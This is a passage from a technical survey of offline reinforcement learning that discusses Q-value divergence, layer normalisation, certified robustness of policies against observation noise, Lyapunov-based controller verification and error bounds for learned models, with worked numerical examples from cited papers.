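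To confirm the theorem, an experiment would have to calculate the constant C for a trained network and compare the resulting bound with measured differences in the network's outputs. Confirming the accuracy claim would also require true values to compare with the estimates.

### When estimates diverge

Some estimates are so large that they must be wrong. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. When Mao and colleagues let ANQ search larger neighbourhoods, the learned values rose, in some runs without limit. The scores first improved and then fell.

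*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains this growth with the neural tangent kernel K. Let x be a recorded state-action pair and x′ the pair from which it bootstraps, the next state with the policy's preferred action. Training moves the estimate at x towards its target, but it also changes the estimate at x′, on which the target depends. If γK(x′, x) is larger than K(x, x), the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

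Suppose the estimates are 5 at x and 10 at x′, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.99. The target is 9.9, so the gap is 4.9. With K(x, x) = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a training step raises the estimate at x to 5.49. If K(x′, x) is 1.5, the same step raises the estimate at x′ to about 10.74, and the gap grows to 5.14. If K(x′, x) is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 4.65.

A kernel value that large is quite possible because the kernel of the two-layer ReLU network without biases is proportional to the length of each input. If x′ points in the same direction as x and is twice as long, the kernel value between x′ and x is twice the value between x and itself. Extreme actions make the input longer, and in the diverging runs the policy's preferred actions moved to the edge of the permitted range.

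For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues replace the comparison of two kernel values with a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which predicts divergence when it is positive. They tested this on D4RL tasks with three-layer networks, without a policy constraint or a delayed copy of the network to supply the targets. As they increased the discount factor, the eigenvalue rose, and the runs where it was positive diverged. With a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, which is when training broke down.

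With Adam, the optimiser that most practical methods use, their theory predicts that the overall size of a diverging network's weights grows in proportion to training time. Its value estimates should then grow as training time to the power of the number of layers. The three-layer networks matched both predictions, so doubling the training time multiplied the estimates by about eight.

This growth affects the constants in the smoothness bounds. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the outputs and the Lipschitz constant by eight. DOGE's theorem assumes no such growth, because it requires one finite constant C for the whole run.

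The explanation relies on an observation that Yue and colleagues can't yet derive. After a certain point in training, the relative kernel values and the policy's preferred actions almost stop changing, even in networks of ordinary width. Their analysis also leaves out the delayed copies of the network that most practical algorithms use.

### Layer normalisation during training

Divergence requires a large kernel value between x and x′, so one remedy is to change how the network generalises. Yue and colleagues found that, in a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, raising the output at (0.1, 0.2) raised the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, which limits the size of the features, the increase was largest at (0.1, 0.2) and shrank with distance.

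They then compared several remedies on data from a simulated two-legged walker. Layer normalisation kept the eigenvalue low and the estimates stable. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, did not prevent divergence, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Imitating the recorded actions lowered the eigenvalue but also restricted the policy.

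That restriction hurts performance when the recorded behaviour is poor. On a large AntMaze task, Yue and colleagues varied how strongly a method called Diff-QL had to imitate the data. With weak imitation, the policy did well at first, then the value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With strong imitation, the policy never got through the maze. Weak imitation combined with layer normalisation gave stable estimates and good scores. Over six AntMaze tasks, layer normalisation raised Diff-QL's average score at the end of training from 29.6 to 80.8.

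Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, normalisation raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. With all the data, it changed the scores only slightly.

The 1% test is harsh because it disrupts bootstrapping. In a complete log, the next state in one transition is usually the starting state of another, so training also corrects estimates there. Random thinning keeps that following transition only 1% of the time. When it is missing, the estimate at the next state depends almost entirely on generalisation, and the distance to the nearest recorded pair is larger.

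These results are good evidence that layer normalisation prevents a common and severe kind of error. They don't measure the errors that remain, such as a normalised network giving a stable estimate of 60 when the true value is 20.

### When good and bad actions look the same

Making a Q function smoother can also harm it. In *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe learned Q functions that are almost flat across all actions. They trained Q functions with IQL, then trained a policy to choose the action with the highest estimate, without constraining it to stay near the data. They compared this policy with a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions given a desired total reward.

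| Robot and data | Highest estimate | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | −4.1 | 91.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.8 | 110.1 |
| Walker2d, expert | −0.2 | 109.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| Walker2d, mixed quality | 91.2 | 66.6 |

The policy that maximised the estimates did better than imitation on mixed data but no better than random on expert data. An expert's actions in a given state are nearly identical and have nearly the same value, so the data contain almost no information about how much worse other actions would be.

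Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car on a line from −5 to 5. The car moves by twice the action. Reaching 0 gives a reward of 100, and each action a subtracts 30a² from the reward. From position 1, an action of −0.5 reaches the goal and gives a reward of 92.5, while an action of 0.5 moves the car away and gives −7.5. They calculated the true Q values and trained a network directly on them, so neither bootstrapping nor wrong labels could cause errors. When the training actions were within 0.5 of the best one, the network learned the true function well. When they were within 0.05, its output was nearly the same for all actions. IQL, which does bootstrap, gave similar results.

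In this experiment, the network trained on expert actions had correct labels at the training points and gave very similar outputs at nearby actions, but its estimates were badly wrong for actions farther away. Bounding the error requires the true function, as well as the network's output, to change little, but over a large enough distance the true value falls sharply while the estimate stays the same.

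Kim and colleagues also measured the kernel between a reference action and other actions in the same state, divided by the kernel of the reference action with itself. When this ratio is 1, a small training step at the reference action changes the value estimates of both actions equally. For the jointed pole and the hopping robot, networks trained on expert data had uniformly high ratios across actions. With medium-quality data, the ratios were high near the reference action and fell with distance.

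High kernel values make it hard for a network to give two actions different value estimates. If both feature vectors have length 1 and their kernel value is 0.99, the vectors are only 0.14 apart. In the linear approximation, a difference of 10 between the two estimates then requires a weight change of length 71. The smoothness bound is tightest when kernel values are high, but the estimates are then of little use for choosing an action.

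Such a network can train without diverging. In the earlier example with one recorded pair, a kernel value of 1 between x and x′ gives γK(x′, x) = 0.99, just below K(x, x), so the gap slowly shrinks. Stable training is therefore not evidence that the critic's estimates distinguish good actions from bad ones.

SQOG deliberately makes value estimates more similar, and the amount of noise it uses sets how far this smoothing reaches. Yao and colleagues varied the noise on six locomotion datasets. The average score was 30.8 with no noise, which removes the smoothing term, 79.7 with noise of up to 0.5, and 56.2 with noise of up to 1. The best amount depended on the dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, recorded while a policy was still learning, the score was highest with no smoothing, at 49.2, and fell to 35.8 with the most noise. Yao and colleagues suggest that these data may already be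 diverse enough, so the added noise only disturbs the estimates for recorded actions.

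## Certificates and tests for policies and controllers

Slight noise in a robot's camera image of a room doesn't change the room itself, so the best action stays the same. To show that the noise does no harm, we only need to show that the policy still chooses the same action. A Lipschitz constant for the network can be used to show this because it limits how much the network's outputs change when its input changes. The argument doesn't require any limit on how fast the true values change.

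### A certificate for the chosen action

Many policies give each available action a score and take the action with the highest one. Suppose the best action leads the runner-up by m, and each score has Lipschitz constant L. An input change of length d can lower the leading score by at most Ld and raise any other score by at most Ld, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Ld. No change smaller than

m / (2L)

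can therefore alter the choice. With a lead of 0.5 and a constant of 2, the certified radius is 0.125. (The classifier certificate had √2 in place of 2 because its constant limited the whole list of scores at once. Here each score has its own limit, so two scores can both move at full speed.)

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a policy network whose scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its certified radius is half the lead. They measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate. Each unit in the network adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results by size and takes a weighted sum, with positive weights that total at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest difference between two inputs. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the policy keeps the same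 action when each pixel changes by up to 5/255, provided its lead is more than 10/255. The network learns to copy an ordinary network's actions, and an extra training term widens the lead in states where the two already agree.

*CROP* (2021) gets a constant for an ordinary learned Q function by randomised smoothing, which here means averaging the function's outputs over Gaussian noise added to the input. If the outputs span a range W and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged function has a constant of at most about 0.8W/σ. This bound is valid but about twice as large as necessary. With a range of 10 and σ = 0.1, the bound is about 80, so a lead of 1 gives a radius of about 0.006. More noise lowers the bound but also blurs the differences between actions. If doubling the noise cuts the lead from 1 to 0.4, the radius falls to 0.005.

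Training can also widen the lead directly, as in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which adds a penalty when the top two Q values are too close. Widening the lead can make the Q values less accurate. In the three-cell corridor, the true values of going down and up from the middle cell are 0.9 and 0.729, so the true lead is 0.171. A network with a lead of 0.5 gets a larger certified radius, but at least one of its two estimates must be wrong by 0.16 or more.

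### The same action may be a bad one

Like a classifier's certificate, this one guarantees that the choice stays the same, but not that it is good. If a policy prefers, by a large lead, a push that sends the cart off the table, it will still choose that push when the camera is noisy. The certificate also covers only changes to the observation. If the cart itself has moved closer to the edge, the right push may be different, and keeping the old choice could be a mistake.

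*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents another approach, which allows the action to change. For each action, the method computes a lower bound on the learned Q value over all the states that the noisy observation might represent, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. If one action has estimates between 2 and 10 across those states and another has estimates between 5 and 6, the method takes the second because its worst case is better. This led to fewer collisions in a collision-avoidance task and higher rewards in cart-pole balancing. But the bounds apply only to the learned Q function, so the second action's true value could be −100 despite its lower bound of 5.

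### From one decision to a whole run

If the certified radius exceeds the size of the disturbance in every state, the policy takes the same actions with and without the disturbance, so it loses no reward. This argument fails if even one state lacks a certificate, because a different action there can lead to states that the undisturbed run never visits. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that a full proof would then have to follow every action the policy might take. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps would give about a million runs. In the video game Pong, one policy had a certificate at every step of the tested runs, but the paper calls it impractical to cover all the random starting positions.

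With continuous actions, almost any disturbance alters the action slightly, so we need to bound the lost reward rather than require the action to stay the same. Nie and colleagues give such a bound for policies that sample actions from a probability distribution. It is a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the disturbance changes that distribution. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 14,000 times the largest reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is useful only if the divergence is below about 0.0002.

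For a policy without randomness, the divergence is infinite if the action changes at all. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for such policies, which is small when the two actions are close. But a small change in the action can still cause a large loss. At the edge of the table, a push of 0.51 instead of 0.50 results in a loss of 0.8, so any limit on the loss also requires knowledge of the environment.

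### Checking a condition on a grid

Lipschitz constants can also extend a check at finitely many points to a whole region. Suppose a controller is safe wherever a function Φ is at least 0, and we can calculate Φ exactly at any point. If Φ has Lipschitz constant K and is at least Kr at some point, it can't fall below 0 within distance r of that point. So if every point in the region is within r of a grid point, and Φ is at least Kr at every grid point, the controller is safe throughout the region.

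For example, let the constant be 5 and the margin 0.1, so each point covers a radius of 0.1/5 = 0.02. In n dimensions, a point at the centre of a small cube with side s is s√n/2 from the corners, so s can be at most 0.04/√n. A unit square needs about (√2/0.04)² = 1,250 points. A unit cube in six dimensions needs about (√6/0.04)⁶, or 5 × 10¹⁰, points. At a million checks per second, the square takes about a millisecond and the six-dimensional cube about 15 hours. In eight dimensions, the check would take about 20 years.

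A loose bound on the constant makes the required number of points much larger still. If we can only show that the constant is at most 50 when it is really 5, we need 100 times as many points in two dimensions and a million times as many in six.

This argument avoids the usual gap between stability and accuracy because Φ is the quantity we care about, not an estimate of it. Φ therefore has no training error at the grid points and can't differ from a separate true function between them. But calculating Φ normally requires knowing the system's dynamics.

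### Proving that a controller is stable

A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. If we can find one for a controller, the system must settle at the target from any starting state inside a region that V guarantees it can't leave.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network as the Lyapunov function V and another as the controller, both with fixed Lipschitz bounds. They allow for disturbances, such as wind, up to a known size. Because a disturbance can always push the system off target, they require V to decrease only when the system is outside a small ball around the target, so the system ends up near the target instead of exactly on it.

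Training penalises violations at sampled states, so a separate check has to cover the states in between. Wei and colleagues start with one large box rather than a uniform grid. The value at the box's midpoint, minus the constant times the distance from the midpoint to a corner, is a lower bound for the whole box. If this bound is negative, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half. With a constant of 5 and a corner distance of 0.05, the bound is the midpoint value minus 0.25, so a box with a midpoint value of 0.5 passes and one with a midpoint value of 0.1 is split.

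This saves work where the condition holds by a wide margin, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Wei and colleagues reduce the number of boxes by using the slope at the midpoint and limits on the network's second and third derivatives. Suppose a box's corners are 0.01 from its midpoint, the slope at the midpoint is 0.5, and the second derivative is at most 20. The lower bound then subtracts at most 0.005 for the slope and 0.001 for the curvature, compared with 0.05 when using a Lipschitz constant of 5.

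The table compares the two approaches on a graphics processor, with a two-layer network for V.

| System | State variables | Condition | Lipschitz bound only | With higher derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | V is positive | 0.16 seconds | 0.31 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | V falls | 0.17 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | V is positive | over 4 hours | 0.35 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | V falls | over 4 hours | 13.3 seconds |
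| Robot arm | 8 | V is positive | over 12 hours | 9.05 seconds |
| Robot arm | 8 | V falls | over 12 hours | 9.53 hours |

The Lipschitz bound alone is faster for the pendulum, because each box takes less calculation, but it fails for the larger systems.

The proofs cover only some of the states. For the pendulum, the region that the system provably can't leave fills about 72% of the box of states Wei and colleagues considered, compared with 23% for a standard controller based on a linear approximation. For the pole on a cart, the region fills 5.4% of the box, compared with 0.19%, and the box includes only leans of up to 0.4 radians. The algorithm can also stop once it has confirmed a condition to within one millionth. For the robot arm, V is required to fall at a rate of only a millionth of the distance from the target, so a run that stopped this way would not strictly prove that V falls.

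The networks' Lipschitz constants don't have to be small. The cart-pole controller has a bound of 84, because balancing a pole takes strong reactions to small leans. V has a bound of 1, but this depends partly on how V is scaled, since dividing V by 10 gives another valid Lyapunov function with a tenth of the constant.

Wei and colleagues state that their method can't certify an unknown system. If someone has a model and a proven limit on its error, the method can treat the error as one more disturbance. An offline dataset alone doesn't provide such a limit, because the error could be large anywhere between the recorded points.

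### Errors that build up in a model

Some controllers plan with a learned model that predicts the next state. To look ten steps ahead, such a controller feeds each predicted state back into the model, so errors can build up. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi et al., 2018) bounds the total error.

Suppose a single prediction is never off by more than Δ, and the model has Lipschitz constant K. If the predicted state is off by e after some number of steps, the next step can stretch that error to at most Ke, and the model adds up to Δ of its own. Starting from an exact state, the error after n steps is therefore at most

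Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

for a fixed sequence of actions. The table gives this bound for Δ = 0.01.

| Constant K | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 13 million |

When K is below 1, the bound levels off at Δ/(1 − K). When K is 1, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, and when K is above 1, it grows exponentially. For random transitions, Asadi and colleagues prove the same result with the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. They also show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

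The same proof works with the true system's constant in place of the model's, so K can be whichever is smaller. If the real system is steep, a very smooth model gives a small K but can't have a small Δ, just as a network with a small constant couldn't fit both pushes at the edge of the table.

Asadi and colleagues saw this trade-off in experiments. They trained models of cart-pole balancing on 15,000 recorded transitions and models of a pendulum on 10,000, capping the networks' weights at different values. They then trained policies inside the models and tested them on the original tasks. Intermediate caps gave the best policies on both tasks.

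The prediction bound also yields a limit on the error in values, for a system with no choice of action. If the reward has constant L_R and γK is below 1, the value calculated with the model differs from the true value by at most

γ · L_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

With γ = 0.9, L_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for K = 1 and 9 for K = 1.1. Unlike a bound on a critic's outputs, it is a claim about accuracy. It requires the error bound Δ to hold in every state, including states far from the data, and a low average error on recorded transitions doesn't establish that.

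### Attacks on policies

Policies can be as fragile as the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares ordinary policies with policies that have a built-in Lipschitz bound.

Barbara and colleagues first trained networks to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best known policy switches sharply between full torque in one direction and the other, and the ordinary network learned such switches. A network with a bound of 4 learned more gradual ones and did almost as well without disturbances, with a total reward of −157 against the ordinary network's −153. When the measurements were delayed by a tenth of a second, or when disturbances of length up to 0.11 were added that were designed to do as much harm as possible, the bounded policy could still hold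 the pendulum upright but the ordinary one could not. A bound of 3 hurt performance, which is unsurprising for a task whose best policy isn't smooth.

The second task was Pong, where the policy takes images as input and scores range from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to the images that would make a winning policy lose. The table gives their results for several ways of enforcing the bound. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Cayley layers use matrices that preserve the length of vectors. Sandwich layers bound the linear steps and the activation function together, so an individual weight matrix can have a norm above 1.

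| Network | Upper bound on constant | Measured lower bound | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not applicable |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | not applicable |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
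| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

(Attack sizes are Euclidean lengths.)

Spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy with a bound of 20 or less. The Sandwich network with a bound of 10 had a similar measured sensitivity and won easily, so the need for a steep policy can't explain the failure. Barbara and colleagues attribute it to the norm product being a loose bound, which left only very smooth networks, none of them good. Training was also much slower with spectral normalisation, so longer runs might close part of the gap.

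The Cayley network's measured sensitivity was closer to its upper bound than the Sandwich network's was, but the Cayley network scored lower and smaller attacks were enough to defeat it. The tightness of the bound therefore doesn't fully explain the results either.

Random noise was again a poor test of the worst case. It beat the ordinary network only at a size of 18.7, while a tailored change of at most 0.38 to any pixel was enough. Even the tailored changes may not be the worst possible, because the attack searched for the largest change in the policy's output at each moment, not the largest loss of points. The last column therefore lists the sizes at which one attack succeeded, not certified radii.

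### Smoother actions without a bound

On a real robot, a policy that reacts to every small fluctuation can wear out the motors. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, reduce these reactions with a training penalty instead of a fixed Lipschitz bound. A second output of the network predicts the next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards that prediction. Another term penalises abrupt changes in how fast the actions change.

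For a simulated arm reaching for a point, the penalties cut Kwak and Hwang's measure of oscillation by 31% and the average error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. For the simulated four-legged robot ANYmal on rough ground, oscillation fell by 18%, while the average return went from 16.7 to 16.1, well within the variation between runs. When the task was lifting a cube, the average return hardly changed, but its standard deviation rose from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang suspect that smoothing limited exploration, so that some runs never learned the task properly.

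Their theory concerns states that could have followed from the same previous state and action, which differ only through noise. Without noise there is only one such state, so the theory places no limit on how much the policy's actions differ between states. The measured improvements don't depend on this theory, but they come only from the runs tested, so they can't certify how the policy will respond to a new disturbance.

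### When tight constraints make training collapse

In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) put the constraint on the model instead of the policy. Their four-legged robot plans by simulating its next movements with a learned model and using the model's gradients to adjust its actions. When a foot hits the ground, velocities change almost instantly, so an accurate model has very large gradients, which make planning hard.

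Each layer had a learned cap on its norm, and a penalty applied when the product of the caps exceeded a budget. An earlier version of this method often failed. It computes each cap from a parameter with the softplus function, which makes the penalty's gradient on that parameter largest for layers whose caps are already small. The gradient is about ten times as large for a cap of 0.01 as for a cap of 10. The first layer's cap can therefore shrink towards 0, which removes most of the differences between inputs before the later layers can use them. In a test on blending two shapes, training collapsed under a budget of 8, even with the penalty a hundred times weaker.

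The same thing happened with a robot model of about 24 million parameters and a budget of 10,000. The product stayed far above the budget for most of training, and then the first layer's cap fell to about 0.01. The model's error over several steps rose from about 0.75 to 1.39, and only 14% of the final trials succeeded. Moore and colleagues fixed this by making each cap the exponential of its parameter, so the penalty pushes equally on every layer. With this change, the model met the budget and had an error of 0.87.

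They then compared a smaller model of this kind with an ordinary network in simulation. Each had five trials per task, and a trial failed if the robot's body or hips touched the ground.

| | Ordinary model | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of one-step predictions | 0.476 | 0.571 |
| Trotting forwards | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Trotting to the left | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Galloping forwards | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

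The smooth model predicted less accurately but controlled the robot better. Moore and colleagues attribute this to its gradients, which were more regular than the ordinary model's noisy ones. Stopping the ordinary model's training early also made its gradients smoother, and the robot then succeeded in all five attempts at trotting to the left but only three of five to the right.

The multi-step error bound grows too quickly to explain this success. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, a network constant of 10,000 allows one step to multiply an error by about 200, and the bound after three steps is about 40,000 times the one-step error. The budget seems to have worked by steering training towards models that are easier to plan with, and its best value came from experiment. Very tight budgets slowed learning, while very loose ones gave models that behaved like ordinary networks.
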